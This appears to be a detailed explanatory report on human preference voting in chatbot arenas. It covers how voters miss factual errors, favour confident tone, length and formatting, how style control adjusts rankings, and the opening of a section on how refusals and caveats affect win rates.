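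The reverse experiment produced a much clearer result. In Search Arena, Gemini without web access faced search models from Google and other companies. Voters preferred the search models in 126 battles and Gemini in 90, with 99 ties. The statistical evidence for this preference was very strong on factual lookups, with a p-value of about 0.00006. However, only the search models' answers came with citations, so part of the preference may be for the citations. The other experiment hid the citations, but its statistical evidence is weaker.

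Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DR-Arena*, built an automated examiner that collects web pages, writes questions from them and marks the answers against the pages. Its ranking of six search models had a rank correlation of 0.94 with that of Search Arena's voters. The only difference was that the examiner swapped Claude Opus 4.1 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, which the voters had ranked fifth and sixth. Gao and colleagues suggest that the examiner penalised Claude for hallucinated numbers that voters overlooked because they liked its writing.

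That may have happened in some battles, but it isn't needed to explain the swap. The two models were 5 points apart in Search Arena, so voters would choose Claude about 51% of the time. The high correlation is also not conclusive evidence that voters notice errors. The examiner gives credit for presentation and helpfulness too, so its scores partly reflect the same preferences as the votes. Some of the other search-model tests that Gao and colleagues compared with the votes ranked the models in nearly the opposite order.

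### Errors in 50 conversations

A voter's chance of catching an error depends heavily on what they already know. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) gives examples from PRISM, a dataset in which paid participants talked to several models and said what they wanted from AI. Truthfulness was the most common wish, and 49% of the 1,500 respondents mentioned it. The researchers then checked the factual claims in a random sample of 50 conversations, spending up to 30 minutes on each claim.

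Most of the conversations were about recommendations, feelings or opinions. Only 12 responses contained factual claims, and 9 of those had at least one error. Most of the errors were plausible, such as a figure that was somewhat off or an invented book title attributed to a real author. Some were "zombie statistics", false numbers that reputable reference works also repeat. Two errors concerned health. One response understated how many women die from pregnancy in the United States, and the other attributed a recommendation on daily sugar intake to the wrong source.

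In two cases, the user picked the answer with the most mistakes. The sample is too small to estimate how often this happens, and the two cases do not show that the mistakes helped those answers win. The users may have had good reasons to prefer them and no reason to suspect the facts. A wrong but plausible number is hard to spot even when reading carefully, and a web search can appear to confirm a false statistic that has been widely repeated.

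Another user, an expert in Italian comics, kept testing the model until it made something up. The commenter who tests models on his own specialities says he looks for errors in the same way when he votes. Most visitors don't know enough about most topics to do this.

In a third case, a user asked whether COVID vaccines were safe and dismissed the factually correct replies as propaganda. The user was paying attention and had a firm view of what was true. A vote from such a user penalises accuracy, and asking them to read more closely would not change it.

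### What careless votes do to a ranking

Zhao and colleagues simulated how much damage inattentive voters like those Surge describes could do to a ranking. They took 55,000 public votes from Chatbot Arena, treated them as correct, replaced some with random votes and recalculated the ranking of 64 models. Among the three models they followed, Llama-2-13B rose from 39th place to 34th when 10% of the votes were random, Mistral-7B fell from 36th to 41st, and Llama-2-7B stayed in 21st.

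Random votes add noise and pull every result towards 50%. If a model should get 64% of the votes against another, and a tenth of the voters choose at random, it gets 0.9 × 64% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 63%. Its rating lead shrinks from 100 points to about 90. Models that are far apart keep their order, but models with nearly equal ratings, which are common on a leaderboard, can easily change places. One of the two models in the simulation gained from the random votes and the other lost.

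Voters who click at random add noise to the ranking but cannot, on average, favour confident errors. Inattention becomes a bias if people who skim are drawn to a particular feature, such as a row of citations, because their votes then favour the same kind of answer. Zhao and colleagues simulated only random voting and could not estimate how many real voters are careless. Careless voters are also hard to filter out, because a random vote on an open question looks just like an honest vote from somebody with unusual taste. The researchers therefore suggest asking voters to explain their choice, or comparing each voter's overall ranking of the models with everyone else's.

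### Are voters becoming more exacting?

If voters miss errors partly from inexperience, they might improve with practice. Chen and colleagues found a rise in "both are bad" votes on unchanged models between May 2023 and August 2024, which looks like a sign of this. Their finer breakdowns show that individual voters became harsher. Among about 24,500 voters, identified by network address, whose votes span at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.9 percentage points a month. Among the small group that judged the same two models more than a month apart, it rose by 2.3 points a month.

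People who joined later also arrived with higher standards. On their first recorded vote, they were more likely to reject the same pair of models, by 1.25 points for each month later they joined. Harder questions do not seem to explain the trend, which changes little after adjusting for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts. Refusals do not explain it either, since the trend is nearly as strong in battles without one.

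Voters can become harsher without noticing more errors. Chen and colleagues model a voter as forming an impression of each answer's quality and pressing "both are bad" when even the better one falls below a personal threshold. Suppose two answers seem to deserve 6 and 4 out of 10, and the voter's threshold is 5. The first answer wins. A year later, the same voter might reject both because the threshold has risen to 7. Or the threshold might still be 5, but the voter now spots a wrong date in the first answer and gives it a 3. The log records the same vote in both cases, and it contains no text, so it can't show whether the first answer had a wrong date.

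Stronger models presumably make fewer errors, so if voters were getting better at spotting errors, the stronger model should win a growing share of the votes that pick a winner. In 2024 that share stayed flat, to within about 2 points, while "both are bad" votes on the same model pairs rose by about 14 points. This pattern is better explained by voters becoming harder to satisfy than by voters noticing more errors. The evidence is not conclusive, because the comparison excludes battles that ended in "both are bad", which may have had the most errors.

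The log also ends in August 2024, before most of the models now on the leaderboard existed. Chen and colleagues suggest using answers with known flaws to distinguish a higher threshold from closer scrutiny. They also propose having people use stronger or weaker AI and then rate the same saved pairs of answers, which would show whether exposure to better models makes people harsher.

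## Does a confident tone win votes when the answer is wrong?

Arena data cannot show whether a confident tone wins votes, because confident answers tend to differ from hesitant ones in other ways. A more capable model may give answers that are more confident, longer and more accurate, and people could be voting for any of these qualities. Experimenters can separate them by changing the tone themselves or by planting errors in good answers. They have found fairly consistently that people report fewer errors in confident answers, but the evidence that tone alone makes people prefer an answer is weaker.

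### Assertive and cautious versions of an answer

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used hidden instructions to vary the tone of five models as they summarised news articles, described products and answered how-to questions. One instruction was to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", another was to be cautious and uncertain, and a baseline version had neither. One group of paid crowd workers marked the errors in each answer, and another rated its overall quality from 1 to 5. The researchers then carefully checked a sample themselves to estimate the true error rates. The models, which included Llama 2 and Falcon, are long out of date, so the rates are weak evidence about current models.

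The table gives the share of answers with a factual error, leaving out refusals.

| Version | According to crowd workers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Baseline | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. They reported about a tenth as many errors as the researchers did in those answers, but more than half as many in the cautious ones.

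The researchers' percentages match counts of 6 in 48, 12 in 59 and 14 in 57, so the assertive answers may not really have been worse than the baseline. But the gap between the crowd and the researchers is too large to be due to chance. The workers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but few can have looked up much. They earned 60 pence for each pair of answers and a median of over £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes looking for seven kinds of error in two answers.

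The hidden instructions also changed the content of the answers. Cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims, and the share of refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%. When asked how to make sloe gin, one cautious model replied that it knew little about sloe gin and explained how to make ordinary gin instead. The cautious versions got the lowest quality ratings, but a rater could reasonably mark that answer down for not answering the question. Ratings of assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68 across the answers, and Hosking and colleagues could not tell whether a confident tone raised the quality ratings or better answers just tended to sound confident.

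Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, isolated tone better by swapping individual words. Each of 800 participants read one AI-written explanation of a moral judgement about a picture and a short text. The hedged version used words such as "might" and "perhaps", and the confident version used phrases such as "definitely" and "without doubt". Some explanations were sound, and others had a planted flaw: a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail.

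Readers reported an error in 50.4% of the hedged explanations, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. These averages seem to include the explanations with no flaw, in which 15.5% of readers reported an error. A confident tone may therefore make people less willing to object, as well as less likely to notice a flaw. The kind of flaw mattered more than the tone. Readers caught 69% of the contradictions but only 39% of the omissions.

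Tone had no detectable effect on how far readers agreed with the judgement or trusted the model, and these are probably closer to what a vote measures than whether readers noticed the error. The study could have missed a small effect, however. Among readers of flawed explanations, those who reported an error rated their agreement at 3.30 out of 7 on average, and those who missed it at 4.08. If noticing the error caused the whole 0.78 difference, a ten-percentage-point drop in the share of readers who notice would raise average agreement by about 0.08. Agreement was 0.08 higher for the confident explanations than for the hedged ones, but a difference that small could easily be chance.

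### Planted errors against short and clumsy answers

An error is only one of the faults a voter may notice in an answer. To compare different faults, Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had GPT-4 write twelve versions of the answers to 40 general questions, with particular faults in each version. Minor errors were mostly invented names or wrong numbers. Major errors were more obvious. One answer on coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

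Crowd workers compared the versions in pairs, as on an arena, and 20 people with master's degrees judged a sample of 200 pairs. These are some of the resulting ratings, on the 400-point scale that Arena uses.

| Version of the answer | Crowd rating | Expert rating |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,091 | 1,162 |
| One minor error | 1,074 | 1,137 |
| Several major errors | 1,025 | 892 |
| Correct, with grammatical mistakes | 1,015 | 1,108 |
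| Correct, but half as long | 970 | 1,029 |

Several major errors lowered an answer's crowd rating by 66 points, while cutting a correct answer to half its length lowered it by 121. By the usual conversion from rating points to vote shares, the long answer with several major errors would get 58% of the crowd's votes against the short correct one, but 31% of the experts' votes. The 31% figure is rough because each expert rating is based on about 33 comparisons. The experts' 270-point penalty for major errors is much less likely to be due to chance.

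Among the full-length answers, the crowd rated the correct one above every flawed version, but penalised errors only lightly. Among the half-length answers, it rated the version with one minor error above the correct one, 1,002 to 970. Even when Wu and Aji asked about accuracy alone, the crowd gave short answers with major errors almost the same rating as short correct ones, 955 against 963. However, the experiment did not vary confidence. GPT-4 recommended the ten cups of coffee in the same even tone as the exercise and sleep in the correct answer, so the result shows that the crowd penalised fluent errors little, but does not show that tone wins votes.

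### When people know an answer is false

A voter who picks a wrong answer may simply have missed the error. In *Fool Me, Fool Me*, Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024) tested how people choose when they know about the error. The researchers recruited 300 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and split them between four experiments. Each person saw five pairs of answers from ChatGPT 3.5, a model that is now obsolete, and chose one answer from each pair.

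In two of the experiments, both answers had the same text, but one showed true statements in bold underlined type and false ones struck out in grey. Participants chose the unmarked version about 60% of the time. This is weak evidence that people like falsehoods, because participants saw the versions side by side and could use the marked one to identify the false statements before choosing the other. Their comments suggest they preferred the unmarked text because it looked neater.

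The other two experiments used questions about events too recent for ChatGPT to know. One answer admitted a possible lack of knowledge, and the other confidently gave false information. Although the instructions explained this difference, about 70% of the choices were for the false answer. The paper's abstract reports 61% and 69% for the two experiments.

One experiment of each kind added a test. After each choice, the rejected answer disappeared and the participant had to judge whether a statement in the chosen answer was true. Participants who judged wrongly had to wait 30 seconds. The test could affect only choices in later rounds, when participants knew to expect it. It cut the preference for unmarked text to 51%, presumably because the marks had become useful. The preference for a falsehood over an admission of ignorance barely changed, at 68%.

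It is unclear what people gain from an answer they know to be false. The same participants agreed that ChatGPT should provide only accurate information, with average scores of 4.1 and 4.8 out of 5. Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues compare this to people who believe in healthy eating but choose junk food. Some participants may also have misread the task or clicked carelessly.

The paper's tables raise further doubts. In the first experiment on admitting ignorance, the breakdown by gender lists the 247 majority choices as votes for the honest answer, but the text says the reverse, so one of the two must have its labels swapped. In the second, people with a bachelor's degree chose the falsehood 76% of the time, while the much smaller groups with more or less education chose it 16% and 10% of the time. The 69% figure is weak evidence for a general claim about human preferences.

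A larger experiment with newer models gives better evidence, although the researchers did not tell participants which answers were false. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people 18 questions each, with answers from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some answers were correct, and the researchers had deliberately made others false. Most participants also saw two or four technical refusals, which read "I'm unable to answer that question", and some groups saw a reason added to the refusal.

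People could often tell that something was wrong with the false answers. They rated them about 0.8 points less accurate than the correct ones on a five-point scale, and were about 0.75 points less satisfied with them. But refusals scored almost two points below the average answer. Refusals that gave no reason got about 1.2 out of 5, where 1 is the lowest possible score. Explaining that the system had found too little or conflicting information raised satisfaction to 1.9 when refusals were rare, but had no significant effect when they were more frequent.

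This preference is easier to understand than the one in *Fool Me, Fool Me*, because an answer that seems doubtful may still be right, while a bare refusal gives people nothing to use. People were also more satisfied with answers that seemed more confident, though they may have judged answers to be confident because they liked them.

Nahar and colleagues found no significant difference in end-of-session ratings of the overall system between people who had seen refusals and people who had not. Someone who uses one assistant for weeks might likewise forgive an occasional refusal. But arena voters judge each battle separately, when their dissatisfaction with a refusal is strongest.

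### Do hedges and confidence labels help?

A model that is unsure can also hedge, using a word or phrase that signals doubt. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested hedges on 404 people who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most had help from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong half the time, and they could also consult any other source. For some of them, half of the search engine's answers included a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems".

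Users who saw first-person hedges got more questions right than those who saw none, apparently because they followed fewer of the wrong answers. The hedges appeared on both right and wrong answers, so they did not show which answers were wrong, but they may have prompted people to check. Impersonal hedges such as "there is uncertainty, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

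The first-person hedges also made people less confident in the system and less likely to agree with it. If votes follow agreement, the wording that helped users most would lose votes. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports that agreement can depend on where the hedges fall. When the experimenters hedged only the AI's wrong contributions, people's acceptance of them dropped from 59% to 34%, and acceptance of the correct ones hardly changed. When the hedges were based on the AI's own uncertainty estimates, 69% of them fell on errors. Acceptance of the correct contributions hedged by mistake dropped from 87% to 49%, though the statistical evidence for this part of the study is weak.

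Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, measured the effect of stated confidence with a much larger sample of 5,151 American AI users. Each person saw one chatbot answer, either right or wrong, about a physics problem, the dose of a blood-pressure drug or how to care for a snake plant. Most participants also saw high or low confidence expressed as a label, a percentage or a phrase such as "plant experts agree".

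People who saw a sign of how confident an answer was rated high-confidence answers 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and low-confidence answers 3.62. They also rated correct answers 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62, so the sign of confidence influenced them about as much as correctness did. Both effects are small, but the small effect of correctness is more worrying because it means people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones.

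After the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer made a significant difference. Trust in the incorrect answers fell by 1.4 points on average, and it fell most when the chatbot had been confident. Arena visitors, however, vote without being told whether an answer is right.

### Why tone stands in for accuracy

These results fit a simple explanation, which is that checking a claim takes time, while noticing its tone takes no extra effort. Most people check only sometimes. In a survey of 1,000 AI users, Warren and colleagues found 39 who never verified answers and 14 who always did. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*, published in May 2026, points out that double-checking can use up the hours that AI saves.

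A voter who does not know the answer and will not look it up has to judge by something other than accuracy. Hosking and colleagues saw this when they showed crowd workers answers that belonged to a different question. Those answers were irrelevant, but their facts were no less accurate, and the researchers had told the workers to judge relevance and accuracy separately. The workers still reported more factual errors in the misplaced answers. They seem to have formed a general impression first and inferred the errors from it.

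Tone is reasonable evidence when it reflects knowledge. Suppose one answer states flatly that the Forth Bridge opened in 1882, and the other says "possibly 1890". The voter has no idea which is right, but assumes that one of them is. Suppose too that, in the voter's experience, people sound sure in 80% of cases when they are right and in 40% when they are wrong. The voter can then compare two possibilities:

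- The confident answer is right and the hedged one is wrong: 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48
- The confident answer is wrong and the hedged one is right: 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08

At odds of six to one, the voter should be 86% sure of 1882, which is the wrong year. The voter has mistakenly applied to models a rule that works for people. If models sound sure 80% of the time whether they are right or wrong, both products are 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16, and tone gives the voter no evidence about which answer is right.

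The rule works for people partly because bluffing is risky. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on how language models express doubt, notes that speakers who sound certain face more scrutiny if they are wrong, while hedging can protect their credibility. The experiment by Warren and colleagues shows that people would hold a chatbot to the same standard if they found out it was wrong. In a battle, they usually vote before they can find out, and without knowing the model's name.

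### When tone should matter less

Knowledge should weaken the effect, since a voter who knows that the bridge opened in 1890 doesn't need clues such as tone. The experts in *Style Over Substance* penalised major errors about four times as heavily as the crowd. But they were not specialists in the topics and spent about two minutes on each comparison, so they may just have been more careful than the crowd.

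Tone should also matter less when an answer is easy to check, but only if people check it. The physics problem in the study by Warren and colleagues asked for the acceleration of a 2 kg block pushed with a force of 4 newtons. The correct answer is 4 divided by 2, or 2 metres per second squared. The incorrect answer was 8, the result of multiplying the two numbers. Anyone who remembered school physics could have caught this error in seconds, yet participants were not significantly better at telling right from wrong on this problem than on the drug dose question.

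Unlike most of these experiments, a battle also shows the voter a second answer, which may contradict the first. A contradiction gives the voter a reason to look the answer up, but it can also make tone more influential. If the voter does not check and the answers are otherwise alike, the voter may have only tone to judge them by.

### How closely do paid participants resemble arena voters?

Arena visitors ask their own questions and may want to use the answers, so they have more reason to care whether an answer is true than someone paid to judge a stranger's question. They also have no quota to meet. But nothing makes them slow down, whereas Wu and Aji made their crowd workers wait 20 seconds before submitting a choice, and Warren and colleagues required at least 30 seconds of reading. Arena voters who skim may rely on tone more than the participants in those studies did.

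The questions also differ, because Wu and Aji left out programming, mathematics and creative writing, which are all common on arenas. Tone probably matters less on those subjects, so the effects in these experiments likely apply to only some battles, mainly those about facts the visitor does not already know.

Most of the experiments also differ from arena voting because they asked people to rate answers rather than choose between them. A small difference in ratings can decide a vote between two otherwise equal answers, but it may not change the vote if one answer is clearly better. Only two teams (Wu and Aji, and Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues) had people choose between two answers, and neither compared a confident and a hedged version of the same false claim.

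## How much of the preference is for length and formatting?

Length and formatting are easier to study than tone because a computer can count them. An arena can measure them in every battle and compare them with the votes, without running a separate experiment. Style control uses this comparison to estimate how strongly they correlate with winning, then recalculates the ratings as if the two answers in each battle had the same length and formatting.

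### How style control works

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (August 2024) introduced the method to explain why GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked surprisingly high and why Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than their reputation among users suggested. LMSYS suspected that voters were rewarding long, heavily formatted answers.

Style control measures four features of each answer: the number of headers, the number of list items, the number of bold phrases, and the length in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. For each feature, it divides the difference between the two answers by their sum. For length, this gives

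relative difference = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

The formula gives −0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens and −0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens, because a 20-token gap is proportionally much larger between short answers. A final step rescales the differences so that 1 equals one standard deviation across all battles, which makes the four features comparable.

The rescaled differences go into the Bradley-Terry model as extra terms, just as the citation counts did in the Search Arena study:

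log-odds that A wins = (strength of A − strength of B) + γ₁ × length + γ₂ × headers + γ₃ × lists + γ₄ × bold

Each γ is a style coefficient. Nobody sets these coefficients by hand. The computer fits them to the votes together with the model strengths.

Suppose length is the only feature, and models A and B meet in 400 battles with no ties. In every battle, one answer has 600 tokens and the other has 300, so the relative difference in length is 300/900, or one third. If the standard deviation of this difference across all battles is also one third, dividing by it gives the longer answer a lead of 1 in every battle.

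| | Battles | Wins for A | Log-odds that A wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrote the longer answer | 300 | 180 (60%) | 0.405 |
| B wrote the longer answer | 100 | 48 (48%) | −0.080 |

The strength gap plus γ must equal 0.405 in the first row, and the strength gap minus γ must equal −0.080 in the second, so the strength gap is 0.163 and γ is 0.243. Multiplying log-odds by 400 and dividing by the natural logarithm of 10 converts them to Arena's scale, where 0.163 is a lead of 28 points for A. Without style control, A's 228 wins in 400 battles would give it a lead of 49 points. The other 21 points come from A having written the longer answer three times as often as B.

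The coefficient comes from comparing battles where A wrote the longer answer with battles where the other model did. If A had written the longer answer all 400 times, these votes could not have shown whether A was stronger or just wordier.

### From experiment to default

In the real votes, LMSYS found a coefficient of 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. Between two equally strong models, a lead of one standard deviation in length therefore gives an answer a 56% chance of winning, while the same lead in bold text gives it 50.5%. When LMSYS left length out of the calculation, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so the higher coefficient at least partly reflects length.

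The ranking changed in the direction LMSYS had suspected. GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th, and Grok-2-mini, a small model from xAI, fell from 6th to 18th. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. The top two models kept their places.

Style control began as an optional view and has been the default on Arena's leaderboard since May 2025, as Huang and colleagues note. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found the style coefficients fairly stable in votes from April to July of that year. But style had different effects in search, so in August 2025 Arena made the unadjusted ranking the default for its search leaderboard. It now publishes both adjusted and unadjusted rankings for text, images, search and documents.

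In April 2025 LMArena tried adding emoji and sentiment to the four original features. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted the answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. With the additions, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. Very negative answers also narrowly beat neutral ones, 54% to 46%, which LMArena attributes to requests such as "Roast me", where the visitor wants to be insulted.

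The win rates by tone are only associations, since a cheerful model may also be a better one. Sentiment also differs from confidence. For example, "The Forth Bridge opened in 1882" is a confident error in a neutral tone. Arena planned to extend the sentiment adjustment to every category, but the style control that Huang and colleagues modelled on Arena's in 2026 includes only the original four features.

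Other operators have adopted the idea. Scale AI, a company that sells training data, runs an arena that adjusts for length, formatting and the time an answer takes to load. Its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* also found that users strongly prefer certain lengths and formats.

### Bold text in the French votes

The French arena Compar:IA provides newer evidence on a wider range of features. In a September 2026 study, Zilinskas and colleagues ranked 116 models using 137,293 decisive votes on French conversations. About 11% of the conversations continued after the vote, so they reconstructed the text each visitor could see when voting. They measured thirteen features of each answer: five kinds of formatting, length, and seven language properties, such as readability and variety of vocabulary.

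The table shows how much an answer's odds of winning rise when it has one standard deviation more of each kind of formatting than the competing answer. All the figures are adjusted for which models wrote the answers.

| Feature | Measured alone | With all five kinds of formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
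| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

These are changes in odds, which sound larger than changes in the chance of winning. A 19% rise turns even odds into 1.19 to 1, or a 54% chance of winning. An 11% rise gives a chance of just under 53%, or about 18 rating points. The last column uses 127,092 votes because some language measures were missing. This does not explain the drop for bold text, because the figure in those same votes was 20.4% before adding length and language.

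Most of the figures shrink from left to right because the features tend to occur together. An answer with many bold phrases usually has headers and lists too, and is often longer. When bold text is measured alone, its figure includes the effects of those other features. None of the columns therefore gives the effect of making a phrase bold in an otherwise unchanged answer.

In the full calculation, being longer than the competing answer raised an answer's odds of winning by 8.3%. The increase was 44.6% among answers shorter than the median of 691 tokens, but only 6.3% among longer ones. This difference is easier to explain if short answers often leave out something the visitor wanted, and long ones seldom do, than if voters simply like length for its own sake.

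Variety of vocabulary had a stronger association than any kind of formatting in the full calculation, at 16.8%. Zilinskas and colleagues measured variety as the share of different words in each stretch of 50. Varied wording may reflect specific information as well as good style, although the association was still 13.3% when they ignored capitalised words, a rough way of excluding names. Visitors have to read an answer to notice its vocabulary, whereas they can see bold text at a glance, so this is some evidence that they do read before voting.

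The two sets of coefficients are on different scales, because LMSYS measured differences in proportion to the size of the answers, while Zilinskas and colleagues used the raw differences. The models, languages and years differ too. The figures therefore don't show that French voters care about bold text and Arena's voters about length.

Bold text was associated with winning in all fourteen subjects examined separately. The association was strongest for politics and government, at 63.7%, followed by law, at 43.9%, and weakest for education, at 15%. Arena's audit found models least accurate on law and government, so formatting may matter most where errors are most common. However, the margins of error are wide for the smaller subjects, and the two results come from different arenas. When the researchers sorted by task instead, the one exception was translation, which has little use for bold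 text and where the estimate was negative but indistinguishable from zero.

### Longer conversations

About 89% of the votes came after a single question and answer. In these battles, using more bold text than the opposing model raised a model's odds of winning by 30.1%, compared with 7.4% when the visitor had asked at least one follow-up question. After controlling for length and language, the figures were 15.8% and 3.1%. The association with vocabulary changed little, from 16.2% to 13.7%.

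Visitors who continue a conversation have seen whether each model follows instructions, accepts corrections and remembers what came before, so they may pay less attention to how the answers look. But visitors choose whether to continue, and those who do may have different questions or more patience to begin with. Zilinskas and colleagues suggest adding and removing formatting at random in both shorter and longer conversations. If their explanation is right, this should change fewer votes in the longer ones.

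### Small effects on votes, large effects on ranks

Style explains little about any single vote. Zilinskas and colleagues could identify the winner in 63.5% of battles from the models' identities and the five kinds of formatting. Adding length and the language measures raised this to 64.2%, so they still got the winner wrong in more than a third of battles.

A small advantage that recurs in every battle can change a model's rank substantially when many ratings are close together. Adjusting for formatting alone left the ratings broadly similar (the old and new ratings had a correlation of 0.985), but Mistral Large fell from 3rd place to 24th and GPT-5.3 rose from 45th to 27th. Adjusting for all thirteen features moved 36 of the 116 models by ten ranks or more. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which formats heavily, fell the most, by 48 places. GPT-5.3, a more concise OpenAI model, rose the most, by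 43 places.

Style control also changes rankings substantially on Compar:IA's public leaderboard, which applies it by default. On 27 July 2026, turning it on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th, so the choice of method determines which company appears to have the best model.

### Does the adjusted ranking track capability better?

Many people would find a ranking with GPT-5.3 at the top more believable than one that puts it 47th because of what they already think of the model. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore compared three versions of the ranking with seven capability benchmarks, which do not depend on votes. These are standard tests of abilities such as mathematics, science and programming. The broadest was the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure from the research organisation Epoch AI. In the table, 1 means that the votes and the benchmark put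 the models in the same order, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated.

| Benchmark | Models compared | Raw votes | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| Aider Polyglot (programming) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

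The adjusted rankings did not agree better with the benchmarks. Adjusting for formatting lowered the agreement slightly on all seven, although each difference was small enough to be due to chance. Adjusting for all the features lowered it on six. The exception, Aider Polyglot, had only ten matching models.

The raw figure of 0.717 shows that votes track capability fairly well. This is compatible with the weak link between preference and factuality in Arena's audit, because a model can be excellent at mathematics and still invent a date in conversation. None of these benchmarks measures how often that happens.

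The comparison also doesn't test the new positions of the models that moved most, GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, because neither was among the 38 models matched to the Epoch index. For two Google models that were matched, style control moved their relative ranking further from the index. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 154.9 on the index and the older Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 140.3, but the public leaderboard put Pro ten places below Flash before style control and fifteen places below it afterwards.

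### Is style a bias or part of the answer?

If voters favour bold text whatever it says, style control removes a bias and should make the ranking fairer. But a good answer may also use bold text to highlight the one step that a reader must not miss, and stronger models may organise their answers better. In that case, style control takes away credit that a model has earned. Zilinskas and colleagues found a positive correlation of 0.60 between models' use of formatting and their ratings, which both explanations predict.

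The same problem affects length. LMSYS gave the example of a reasoning question, where an answer that shows its steps is longer and may also be better. The adjustment treats these steps the same as padding. By contrast, when Arena found in May 2026 that votes from a new kind of battle favoured the model on the left, it added a term to cancel the advantage. That correction is easy to defend because an answer's position on the screen is unrelated to its quality.

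Benchmarks cannot settle the matter either, because they measure whether a solution is correct and give no credit for making it easy to follow, which visitors may reasonably value. Better evidence would come from showing people the same content with and without formatting. LMSYS said in 2024 that it wanted to run randomised trials of this, and two years later Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for one. They recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side until someone runs such a trial. The gap between a model's two positions shows how much its rank depends on presentation, without implying that either is the true one.

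### What style control does to errors and refusals

Style control adjusts for differences in length and formatting but does not check whether answers are true. Suppose a visitor asks when the Forth Bridge opened, and both models reply in one plain sentence of the same length. One gives 1882 and the other gives the correct year, 1890. Every style term in the formula is zero, so if the visitor picks 1882 because it sounds more certain, the vote counts exactly as it would have without style control.

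Style control can help a little when errors come with length. A model that wins by padding its answers with doubtful facts loses some of the benefit, but a model that adds true and useful facts loses just as much, because the formula counts their tokens the same way. Arena argues that rewarding style is not wrong and that stylish answers that hide plain errors are the bigger worry, which is why it began to measure factuality directly.

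LMSYS mentioned that arenas could treat words typical of refusals as another style feature, but did not include them among its four. Because refusals are usually short, style control unintentionally adjusts for them anyway. Suppose two equally strong models give a refusal of 30 tokens and an answer of 600, and leave formatting aside. The relative difference in length is −570/630, or about −0.90. With the standard deviation of one third from the earlier example, that is −2.7 on the rescaled measure, and LMSYS's coefficient of 0.249 turns it into a 34% chance of winning. Under this formula, the refusal would lose about two times in three because of its length alone, and the model's rating falls only if its refusals do worse than that. The coefficient comes mostly from battles between ordinary answers of different lengths, so there is no reason to expect the adjustment to match how visitors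 vote on refusals.

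## How much does a refusal or a caveat cost in a battle?

Refusals lose some votes because they are short, but measuring their full effect requires identifying them and comparing their results with those of ordinary answers. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) did this for 49,938 battles from Chatbot Arena. Ethical refusals won 8% of the time, compared with 36% for ordinary answers. Caveats lowered the win rate far less, and in the raw figures one kind seems not to have lowered it at all.

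### How Pasch sorted the answers

The battles come from a release of 57,477, about 86% of which consist of a single prompt and two answers. Pasch excluded longer conversations because visitors may use later turns to clarify a request or trick a model into complying, which makes the vote harder to interpret.

Pasch divided the answers into five types: normal answers, ethical refusals, technical refusals, ethical caveats and technical caveats. An answer has an ethical caveat if, for example, it gives a visitor the formula they requested for winning back gambling losses after a disclaimer that the model does not encourage betting. An answer has a technical caveat if, for example, a visitor asks for Real Madrid's weekend line-up and it suggests a likely team after a disclaimer that the model cannot know the actual one.

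Pasch classified an answer that cites both ethics and a lack of ability as an ethical refusal. An answer that declines the request but offers something else still counts as a refusal, such as one that won't discuss illegal drugs but offers to discuss legal alternatives.

To find examples, Pasch searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", which turned up about 6,700 battles. One person labelled all 3,500 answers in 1,750 of them. Pasch used these labels to train a classifier based on the language model RoBERTa, which then sorted the rest. It correctly classified 88% of the labelled answers kept out of the training.

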